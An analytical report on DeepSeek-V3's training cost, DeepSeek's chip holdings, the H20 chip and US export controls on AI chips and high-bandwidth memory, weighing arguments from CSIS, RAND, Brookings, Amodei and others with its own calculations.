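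DeepSeek disclosed that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. One test of 8-bit arithmetic, for example, used a model of about 230 billion parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues, a model of that size needs about 155 billion operations per token. Training it on a trillion tokens at V3's speed would take about 112,000 chip-hours, and the test needed two such runs, one with 8-bit arithmetic and one without. Together, the two runs would have used about 8% as many chip-hours as V3 itself.

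In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to estimate DeepSeek's total spending. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They add that the company had about 150 employees and reportedly offered some recruits more than $1.3 million. The V3 table also leaves out the cost of serving users and the cost of R1, although DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of an R1-series model.

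These omissions matter less when the comparison is with another single training run. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. The popular comparison of DeepSeek's millions with American billions was between the cost of one run and the entire budgets of other companies.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, bought its first large stock of AI chips before the controls existed. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that it had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies owned as many. All four were large technology firms. The H800s came later, during the year or so in which Nvidia could legally sell them to China. How many DeepSeek owns beyond the 2,048 that trained V3 is a matter of outside estimates. The most detailed one comes from SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous industry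 sources:

| Chip | Estimated number | Sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Legal until August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal in January 2025 |

The H800s, H100s and H20s add up to the figure of 50,000 that circulated in early 2025, often in garbled form. Amodei admits that he had told interviewers DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, in a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, mention a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. The differences are important. A fleet of 50,000 H100s would imply smuggling on a grand scale, while 50,000 H800s could all have been legal purchases. SemiAnalysis' mix consists mostly of H20s, which compute about 6.7 times more slowly than an H100. Measured by computing speed, it is worth roughly 24,500 H100s:

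20,000 + 30,000 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 24,500

This weakens one of Amodei's arguments. He wrote that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than the major American companies, because its 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what they had. Adjusting for the slow H20s raises that factor to between four and six.

The 10,000 H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate, since DeepSeek could only have obtained them illegally and would have had good reason to hide them. Such a purchase was feasible. In mid-2024 journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". The analyst Ben Thompson argued that DeepSeek must have used H800s, because V3's methods make most sense on chips with slow links. CSIS finds this persuasive for V3,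 but not for the company's whole fleet. However, most of those methods deal with InfiniBand traffic, which an H100 cluster would also have had to handle, so they are weaker evidence for H800s than they appear.

Whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s makes little difference to the cost of V3. The two chips do the arithmetic of AI training equally fast, so a secret run on H100s would probably have taken a similar number of hours.

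### Where the saving came from

Commentators often compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. Meta gives its training time as 30.84 million H100 hours, about eleven times V3's total. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use the same ratio as a rough measure of V3's efficiency, but they warn that the models differ in several ways at once. Published figures make it possible to separate the main ones, because

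chip-hours = tokens × operations per token ÷ operations per chip-hour

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | V3's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 times |
| Operations per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 times |
| Operations per chip-hour | 1.24 × 10¹⁸ | 1.33 × 10¹⁸ | 1.07 times |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 times |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the operations per token, which V3's mixture of experts keeps low. DeepSeek also trained on slightly less text and got about 7% more arithmetic out of each chip-hour. (The last figure rises to 12% if one counts only V3's pre-training hours.)

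Even the 7% may have little to do with chips running faster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 16,384 H100s each ran at 400 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek's chips ran at 385 trillion or 432 trillion, depending on how one counts the attention calculation. But Meta's cluster was eight times as large and had 419 unplanned interruptions in one 54-day period. DeepSeek also had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak speed than the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. V3 still ended up with about the same speed per chip, which suggests that communication and other overheads absorbed much of the benefit.

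If DeepSeek had done only as much arithmetic per chip-hour as Meta did, V3 would have taken about 3.0 million chip-hours and cost $6.0 million, which would have made the same headlines. Training a model like Llama on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips at V3's speed would have taken about 19 months.

DeepSeek's communication methods made the run practical on H800s, but most of the headline saving came from elsewhere. On the rough estimate given earlier, a training step would have taken about 34 seconds instead of 20 if DeepSeek had not overlapped communication with computation. That would have raised the total to about 4.8 million GPU-hours, still less than a sixth of Llama's, and the cost to about $9.5 million. Both figures would have been somewhat higher without the other measures that reduced traffic. The communication methods also helped preserve the tenfold saving in arithmetic, because the mixture-of-experts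 design behind that saving creates the traffic. A developer that couldn't handle the traffic would have lost a good part of the saving.

This breakdown explains why V3 took so few GPU-hours to train, but not why it performed so well. It is easy to build a model that does a tenth of the arithmetic, but hard to make it perform about as well as Llama or better, as V3 did. V3's performance presumably owes something to its much larger total number of parameters, its training data and what it learned from R1.

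The famous ratio is also partly a result of Meta's cautious design for Llama, which required an unusually large amount of computation. Meta's engineers had plenty of H100s and knew about mixtures of experts, but they chose a conventional design to keep training stable. Compared with Qwen-72B, a smaller conventional model from the Chinese company Alibaba, V3 has only a 1.6-fold advantage in operations per token.

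### Did scarcity produce the methods?

Two days after the stock market fell, the think tank Brookings published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Brookings argues that engineers with abundant chips feel less pressure to use them well. Chinese engineers could not get enough chips, so they looked for efficient methods and innovated in ways their American counterparts did not. Brookings expects that once China can make advanced chips itself, it will have both the capacity and the methods. The commentary says its argument depends on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate.

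The cost figures are plausible, but their breakdown fits this argument poorly. Most of the saving comes from the mixture of experts, which did not result from the controls, since researchers had published language models of this kind by 2017. Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had also been training in 8-bit arithmetic for some time. They credit DeepSeek with a new method of compressing the KV cache, which those laboratories noticed. But DeepSeek released that method in May 2024, before any American rule limited the memory on a chip.

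The H800's slow links may still have contributed to DeepSeek's choice of a mixture of experts. Meta trained Llama with tensor parallelism across the eight chips of each server, a technique that DeepSeek found inefficient over the H800's reduced NVLink, so a conventional model of Llama's size would probably have suffered more from the slow links than V3 did. With about two thousand chips for a training run, DeepSeek also had good reason to choose a design that needs less arithmetic, but so would a small company in any country. Nothing published shows how much either consideration influenced DeepSeek.

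CSIS and RAND, another think tank, both reply that every leading AI company works on efficiency because it saves money. CSIS adds that High-Flyer, whose business includes high-frequency trading, was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls and before DeepSeek existed. It concedes that the H800's limits steered DeepSeek towards particular kinds of efficiency. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that if a shortage of computing power really improved research, small companies with few chips would lead the field.

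This last reply only partly answers Brookings, whose argument requires only that scarcity turn some effort towards efficiency. A laboratory could become more efficient in this way while growing weaker overall. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) concedes some truth in the idea that necessity is the mother of invention, but adds that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing resources.

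Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek may have needed many chips to learn how to get by with few. Its 10,000 A100s gave it room for trial and error that most start-ups lack. Their explanation is plausible because testing 8-bit arithmetic takes a lot of computing, but nobody outside the company knows how much its experiments used.

CSIS also makes two points that concern the value of the controls more than the origin of DeepSeek's methods. The first is that China might have been further ahead without the controls, which is a reasonable guess but can't be tested. The second is that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for buyers elsewhere, mostly in the United States. This seems sound for as long as the shortage lasts.

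### Was V3's low cost on trend?

Defenders of the controls also argued that V3's cost should not have surprised anyone. RAND says the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months over twelve years. CSIS uses an estimate of threefold progress per year. Amodei guesses about fourfold per year, including gains from better hardware.

Compared with Llama, V3 looks well ahead of the trend. At these rates, a tenfold reduction in operations should take between 20 and 27 months, but the two models were released only five months apart. Meta chose a conventional design for Llama, which suggests that much of the gap arose because Llama was behind the trend rather than because V3 was ahead of it.

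Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. He expects a year's normal progress to make an equally good model about four times cheaper. He also judges V3 to be worse than the American models by the equivalent of a factor of two in cost, so he would expect it to be eight times cheaper. If Sonnet's training cost of "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, the trend implies a cost of $2.5 million to $6.3 million for V3. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is near the top of that range, which fits Amodei's verdict that V3 was on trend at best. But without the adjustment for quality, the range is $5 million to $12.5 million, and V3 looks on trend or somewhat better.

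The claim that V3 lay near the trend is probably right, but it rests on an undisclosed cost and a judgement of quality, both from the head of a competing company who was arguing for stricter controls. It also does not explain what caused DeepSeek's part of the progress.

Amodei and CSIS agree that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory demonstrated the expected gains first. Defenders of the controls need to explain this, since one purpose of the policy was to stop Chinese developers from keeping up.

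### The time-lag argument

Their explanation was that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, a year after the rule of October 2023, but it used chips that the earlier rule had let through. RAND blames the Commerce Department's slowness in correcting that rule, and Heim and Huang call the rule of October 2023 the first real restriction on AI chips. (Heim co-wrote both pieces, so they are not independent opinions.)

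A ban on sales doesn't affect chips that a company already owns. Heim and Huang write that in early 2025 Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips bought before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. They expected the controls to hurt when Chinese companies needed to expand or replace their equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation made the same prediction and pointed out that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Because the 2023 performance limit is fixed while Nvidia's chips improve, the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy should widen with each generation. The foundation also argued that the controls aim to limit China's total training capacity, and a single good model is weak evidence of that capacity.

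The argument is convincing as an account of V3. The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, so V3 is not evidence that the 2023 rule failed. It is less clear how much an earlier rule would have changed. RAND says that DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, whose computing speed is 6.7 times lower than the H100's. At the same utilisation, 2,048 H20s would have needed over a year to train V3, and finishing in two months would have taken about 13,700 of them. That would have been a serious burden, but SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek had more than twice that many.

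Almost everyone who defended the controls quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His remark and the claim that the controls had not yet had much effect can both be true, despite the apparent tension, if the controls kept DeepSeek from buying more chips but did not affect the ones it already had. V3's network suggests this was the case, since DeepSeek filled only about an eighth of its capacity. Liang's remark also does not refute Brookings, since a shortage can hurt a company and still push its engineers towards efficiency.

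A second remark by Liang is weaker evidence than CSIS suggests. CSIS reports him saying that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same results, and treats this as the penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100. In the longer quotation that Heim and Huang give, half of the fourfold gap comes from using training data less efficiently, which is unrelated to links between chips. A penalty of that size is also hard to reconcile with V3's speed per chip, which was close to what Meta got from H100s. RAND's view that the H800 matched the H100 fits that speed better, although it makes the first version of the controls look weaker.

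CSIS cites DeepSeek's outages of early 2025, when the company temporarily stopped accepting new users, as further evidence of a shortage. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that the company lacked the capacity to serve everyone. That may well be right, but a sudden rush of users can overwhelm even companies with many more chips. CSIS itself mentions that OpenAI had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it was short of GPUs.

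### What evidence could settle the dispute

A University of Virginia group's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, published in April 2025, reports no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. The group could not confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, but it calculated that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on them. It considered a direct test slow and expensive, since that would have required buying the chips and reproducing DeepSeek's low-level software. It thought that power consumption, materials and staffing would give better clues. The group also took DeepSeek as a sign that controls can drive rivals to innovate, but it did not try to separate the effect of the controls from the trend.

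Outsiders can check part of the claim more easily. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so anyone can work out the operations per token, and the reported speed per chip is plausible because Meta achieved much the same. The number of training tokens is harder to verify, as Amodei notes. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text, the run would have taken about twice as many chip-hours. The company's figures are at least consistent with one another. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and running 2,048 chips for 54 days uses the reported 2.66 million chip-hours.

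In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited Nvidia's records in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the letter, Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek achieve large gains in training efficiency, so DeepSeek's engineers had access to American expertise. The letter also quotes an internal Nvidia report that gives the figure of 2.788 million H800 hours. This adds little support for the figure, because the quoted words exactly match a sentence in the V3 report, and Nvidia's staff may have copied it.

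A fair comparison of the H800 and the H100 would need software adapted to each chip, because code written around the H800's weaknesses would not run the H100 at its full speed. A small difference in speed would support RAND's view of the H800, while a large one would mean that the first controls slowed Chinese training more than V3's figures suggest.

Whether scarcity produced the methods depends on when and why laboratories developed them. Brookings' case would be much stronger if DeepSeek's internal records showed that it chose a mixture of experts, or compressed the KV cache, because it could not get more chips. Records of similar work inside American laboratories at the same time would favour CSIS. Researchers could test Heim and Huang's suggestion against logs of DeepSeek's earlier experiments. If most of the groundwork ran on thousands of A100s, the company's early access to plentiful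 chips explains some of what Brookings attributes to scarcity.

The time-lag argument needs a deadline, or its defenders can always say that the controls will take effect later. Amodei came close to setting one when he predicted that the most capable systems would require millions of chips in 2026 or 2027. If he and the others are right, Chinese developers should fall further behind in their largest training runs and struggle to serve many users as their older chips age, however efficient their methods become. If they keep pace with a much smaller stock of chips, the argument is wrong. The US government has complicated this test by changing the rules, restricting the H20 in April 2025 and approving some sales of the more powerful H200 that December. If a Chinese laboratory keeps up, the reason could therefore be better software or newly available chips, and researchers could distinguish the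 two only by counting its chips.

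## The H20: a chip with reduced compute and ample memory

After the United States banned sales of the H800, the H20 became the best Nvidia chip for AI that Chinese companies could buy without a licence. Nvidia designed it around the rule of October 2023, which limits a chip's total computing speed and its speed per unit of silicon area, but not its memory or links. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. To stay under the density limit of 3.2 as well, it needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia already had a chip that large. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it builds the H100 and related products on a single design, which is among the largest ever manufactured. SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

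| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 TFLOP/s | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The memory figures come from Liu (2026), *Think Before You Grid-Search*, a study of how to run language models on H20s. The H20's 16-bit speed and link bandwidth come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. The dense speed, which matters for most AI work, is half that.

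The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing speed, 120% of its memory and 119% of its memory bandwidth. Its links again run at full speed.

DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links are of little use on the H20. Its NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, over six times the 72 GB/s calculated earlier for V3's expert traffic. High utilisation should be easier to reach than on the H800, but the H20's peak computing speed is much lower. Even at 100% of its 8-bit peak, an H20 would reach only 296 TFLOP/s, compared with the 385 TFLOP/s DeepSeek got from each H800 while training V3.

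### Why the same chip is slow at training and fast at generating text

A conventional model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 70 GB. To generate a token for one user, the chip reads all 70 GB and performs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. Reading takes 20.9 milliseconds on an H100, at 3,350 GB per second, and 17.5 milliseconds on an H20. The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, and the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic limits the speed.

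| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one token for one user | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Process a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Train on a trillion tokens with 1,000 chips | 12 days | 82 days |

The first two rows assume peak speeds, and the third assumes 40% utilisation at 16 bits. All three leave out attention, which takes more work as the text gets longer.

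The H20's lead in the first row shrinks and then disappears as an operator serves more users at once, because each user adds arithmetic. For this model, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at 37 users on the H20 and at about 295 on the H100. But each user also needs a KV cache, and the model leaves 10 GB of memory free on the H100, compared with 26 GB on the H20. Divided among 295 users, 10 GB is 34 MB each, enough only for a short exchange. An operator with a single H100 would usually run out of memory long before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

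Liu worked through a more realistic case, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters on 16 H20s. With 64 requests of about 8,000 tokens each, generating text takes about 11 operations for every byte the chips read from memory. An H20 can perform 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and an H100 about 590. If the software achieves 80% of the memory bandwidth, the H20 uses 12% of its arithmetic capacity, and by the same calculation an H100 would use about 1.5%. Most of the computing speed that Nvidia removed to satisfy the rule would have been idle in this kind of work.

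These limits are calculated, though Liu checked some of the inputs on a real cluster, where the H20's memory reached 81% of its advertised bandwidth. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) also finds that data-centre GPUs have far more arithmetic capacity than text generation can use. For smaller operators, it proposes a chip with less compute and more memory capacity, but with lower bandwidth to save money. Part of the H20's design therefore makes commercial sense even without export rules.

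Memory capacity also determines how many chips an operator needs to serve a model at all. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Eight H800s hold 640 GB and eight H20s hold 768 GB, so the model fits in one H20 server but needs two H800 servers, which must exchange data over the slower InfiniBand. The same is true of later models. According to vLLM's *Hy3 preview*, a guide to running a 2026 model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, the model fits on eight H20-3e chips, a version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory, but not on eight 80 GB H100s.

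Software can let this memory serve more requests. DeepSeek's compressed KV cache cannot be divided among chips under tensor parallelism, so each of Liu's 16 chips would have to keep a full copy, and the system could hold only about 70 requests at once. If each chip instead handles the attention for its own users, the cache is not duplicated and the capacity rises to about 644. However, tensor parallelism is 2.4 times faster for a single user.

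Other adaptations suit the H20 poorly. Some attention methods reduce memory traffic by doing more arithmetic with each byte they read, which helps on an H800. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on attention methods for different chips, calculates that such a method, tuned to the H800, is limited by arithmetic speed on the H20-3e and leaves its memory partly idle. The H20 also processes prompts slowly, which is a particular weakness for AI agents that read long documents. A company that has both chips can reduce this problem by processing prompts on H800s and generating answers on H20s.

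### "Whack-a-Chip" and Hunyuan-Large

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), of the University of California, Berkeley, drew a much broader conclusion from the H20 before DeepSeek was widely known. In *Whack-a-Chip*, they argued that Chinese laboratories could use better software to overcome any export rule based on hardware thresholds. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024. It has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them per token. Tencent reported that it beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses much more compute, on many tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 88.4 against Llama's 85.2.

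Gupta and colleagues say that Tencent trained this model on H20s and explain how it could have done so. A mixture of experts reduced the arithmetic per token. Sixteen-bit numbers took half the memory of 32-bit ones and made the calculations faster. DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library, split the parameters and other training data across many chips (sharding), and the H20's large memory reduced the need for workarounds. A direct connection between the memories of different chips kept communication overhead down. They argue that if ordinary software could make a permitted chip capable of training leading models, the government would have to restrict one chip after another, and manufacturers with a large market at stake would always supply the next one.

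The evidence that Tencent trained the model on H20s is weak. Gupta and colleagues say the README file that accompanies the model explicitly states this, but a November 2024 copy of the file on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, contains no such statement. According to that copy, Tencent tested its scripts for fine-tuning, the further training with which a user adapts the finished model, on H20s and found that full fine-tuning needs at least 32 chips. The file also says that 16 H800s or H20s can run the model at 16-bit precision. The DeepSpeed scripts that Gupta and colleagues analyse belong to this fine-tuning kit. Tencent may still have used H20s for the original training, which takes vastly more computation, but neither the file nor the code shows whether it did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code shows only that the scripts suit a modern Nvidia data-centre chip.

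Even if Tencent did train the model on H20s, it is hard to judge from this example whether the threshold worked, because the paper gives neither the number of chips nor the training time. At six operations per parameter, Hunyuan-Large needs about 312 billion operations per token. A cluster of 2,048 H20s at 40% utilisation would need about 30 days for every trillion tokens, while the same number of H100s would need about four and a half days. Tencent could make up the difference only by using more chips or training for longer, which is the burden the controls are meant to impose.

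The methods on the paper's list do not narrow this gap either. Like the mixture of experts, the others predate the controls. Google introduced the 16-bit format in 2019, and Microsoft researchers published the sharding technique in 2020. American developers use all of them on H100s. In the simple model of output given earlier, they raise A or u for both sides and leave the ratio of computing speeds unchanged. Gupta and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe the methods as part of a field-wide change and point out that American universities, which are also short of good chips, rely on them. Their argument is stronger against a policy that aims to keep a fixed capability out of China.

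Their case also depends on how much weaker the H20 is than the H100. They write that it offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, citing an article with "28% lower performance" in its headline. According to the specifications, its computing speed is 15% of the H100's. If it were three-quarters, four H20s could replace three H100s, and the rule would be little more than a nuisance. In fact, matching one H100 in training takes nearly seven H20s. The H20's relative performance depends heavily on the task, though, and for generating text three-quarters may be too low.

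Tencent's file provides better evidence about running models. At 16 bits, Hunyuan-Large takes up 778 GB, slightly more than the 768 GB on eight H20s, so Tencent used 16 chips. With the parameters stored at 8 bits it needed only eight, and the speed for one user barely fell, from 20.2 tokens per second to just under 20. This supports the paper's claim that lower precision lets limited hardware do more. But both speeds are far below what the chips allow. Sixteen H20s can read the 104 GB of active parameters in 1.6 milliseconds, which would allow about 600 tokens per second, and Tencent's software reached about 3% of that.

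Gupta and colleagues are right that Nvidia would keep designing products to fit each new rule, but the second round of rules reduced the speed of the chips available to Chinese buyers far more than the first. The A800 kept the A100's 16-bit speed, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as 312 TFLOP/s, and the H800 kept the H100's 989 TFLOP/s. The H20, which came out later than both, offers 148 TFLOP/s.

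The gap in speed has since widened, as defenders of the controls predicted, but the gap in memory is much smaller. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, computes about 15 times as fast as the H20 at 16 bits but has only twice the memory and twice the memory bandwidth. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300, the best American chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the H20's total processing performance. That figure reflects the B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, and at 8 bits the ratio is again about 15.

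The paper proposes that, instead of relying on thresholds, the government identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them and train models on restricted hardware to learn what foreign developers could achieve. This would at least provide the measurement that the paper's example lacks.

### The licence requirement of April 2025 and its reversal

By early 2025 the strongest objection to the H20 concerned its use for running models. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 generate long chains of text before they answer, and developers train them partly by having them generate many attempts at a problem. Heim and Huang point out that generating this text depends more on memory than on arithmetic, which makes the H20 useful for developing models as well as for serving users. They add that AI companies were already using 60% to 80% of their computing power for deployment before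 reasoning models arrived. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic performance, which matters most for conventional training, just before a growing share of the work came to depend more on memory.

RAND also saw an inconsistency with the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory. China could no longer freely import the memory on its own, but it could still buy 96 GB of it inside every H20. Chinese companies had at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, according to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, but early in 2025 they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models. Some may have been stockpiling, since many buyers expected a ban.

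On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that the requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, whatever its computing speed. The government thus brought back a test of interconnect bandwidth, 18 months after dropping the first one, and applied a test of memory bandwidth to complete accelerators for the first time. Fortune (2025) reported that the new controls also covered AMD's MI308, a rival chip for the Chinese market.

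The official reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. This concern differs from RAND's, and the H20's fast links matter more in a supercomputer than in serving a model from a single machine. Nvidia (2025) sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, but the restriction led it to take a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had a use for.

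The policy lasted about three months. In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a truce in its trade war with China, according to Fortune. But on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied the risks, and Chinese officials then discouraged domestic firms from buying the chip. In December 2025 the administration went further and approved sales to selected customers of the H200, which has the H100's computing speed and more memory than the original H20.

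### Whether to sell such a chip

The argument against selling the H20 is that the sales give Chinese companies much of what they need to run advanced models. Each chip performs roughly as well as an H100 at generating text, and running models takes up most of the industry's computing. The effect is immediate and grows with every chip sold. Heim and Huang add that the military and political importance of this capacity depends on how it is used. A state needs many chips to monitor a whole population with AI, but a single user with a dangerous purpose may need only a few, so a ban on the H20 would hardly hinder that person.

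The argument against a ban is that it creates a protected market for Chinese chip makers. Companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to order from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, whose revenue then pays for better chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a precedent, Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the Industrial Revolution. Gupta and colleagues consider software the biggest hurdle for Chinese chips, and engineers without Nvidia chips have more reason to improve it.

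The effect of banning the H20 depends largely on what limits Chinese chip production. If domestic chip makers lack customers, a ban helps them. If they lack manufacturing equipment and memory, they cannot make many more chips in the short run even with extra orders, and a ban mostly reduces the total number of chips that Chinese companies have. The evidence for 2025 favours the second view. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the production capacity of Huawei and its Chinese peers was 5.3% of Nvidia's that year and would fall to 2.2% by 2027, and RAND attributes Huawei's lag to the controls on chip-making equipment. Over a longer period, the extra orders could matter more, because revenue and practical experience also help manufacturers overcome technical limits.

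In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20, as though they too believed that sales would hold back the domestic industry. But if they are willing to turn the chips away for that reason, the United States cannot rely on sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

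## DeepSeek-V4 and the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory

Chinese chip makers can replace banned Nvidia chips only if they can get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to package with their own processors. The United States did not control HBM as a product until December 2024. DeepSeek-V4, previewed in April 2026, is a good test of whether software can defeat such a restriction. Its KV cache for very long texts is a tenth the size of that of its predecessor, V3.2.

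### What the December 2024 rule covers

An HBM stack consists of several DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, piled on top of one another and wired together vertically. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of these stacks. The United States restricted their sale to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. It covers memory that exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre on this measure:

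memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre, or 220 GB/s for a stack of 110 square millimetres. A stack of that size using HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, supplies about 1,200 GB/s, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Officials limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth per stack because chip designers could otherwise avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks.

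Stacks from South Korea also need a licence if their makers used certain American technology or equipment. Officials presume denial when the buyer is headquartered in China. A narrow exception allows stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, generally for use in chips that stay under the performance thresholds. The exporter must sell them directly to the chip's designer and ship them directly to the plant that packages the chip. If that plant does not belong to an American or allied company, the exporter must also check that the finished chips contain as many stacks as it sent, and resolve or report any discrepancy above 1%.

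The rule does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Officials judge such a product by the processor's performance, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which has 96 GB of HBM, until April 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for the restriction. A faster processor needs more memory and more bandwidth to reach its full speed, so poor memory makes each accelerator less useful. Chinese AI chips also relied on imported HBM, and officials wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips. The supply of HBM stacks limits the number of accelerators. An accelerator with 128 GB needs eight stacks of 16 GB, so a million stacks are enough for 125,000 accelerators.

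The same rule made it harder for Chinese companies to manufacture HBM. Earlier rules had already restricted equipment for factories that make advanced DRAM, defined as having a half-pitch (a measure of how finely a manufacturer can pattern the chip) of 18 nanometres or less. A manufacturer could stay outside that definition and still fit more memory into the same area by redesigning the memory cells or stacking the chips. The new definition covers DRAM with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A stack's density is its total capacity divided by its footprint, so a 24 GB stack that occupies 110 square millimetres has about six times the threshold density.

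### How latent attention shrank the cache

When a model produces a new token, each layer compares a list of numbers for that token, called the query, with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more the value stored with it contributes to the result. In large models, each layer has many attention heads that make these comparisons in parallel and pick up different relations in the text.

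Storing keys and values for every head would take a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers, so each layer would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. Meta reduced this to 2,048 with a common technique called grouped-query attention, in which each group of 16 heads shares one set of keys and values, leaving eight sets.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024, compresses the keys and values of all heads together. A learned matrix condenses each token's representation into 512 numbers, called the latent vector. The cache holds this vector and another 64 numbers that encode the token's position. Other learned matrices can recover each head's keys and values from the latent vector, and the software can merge these matrices into neighbouring calculations so the chip never has to write out the full keys and values.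 DeepSeek trains all these matrices along with the rest of the model, so the model learns to work from the compressed form.

Zhao and colleagues give the resulting cache sizes per token for three models. They follow from the models' dimensions, at two bytes per number:

| Model | Layers | Numbers stored per layer | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 2,048 | 516 KB | 516 GB |
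| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80 | 2,048 | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 576 | 70 KB | 70 GB |

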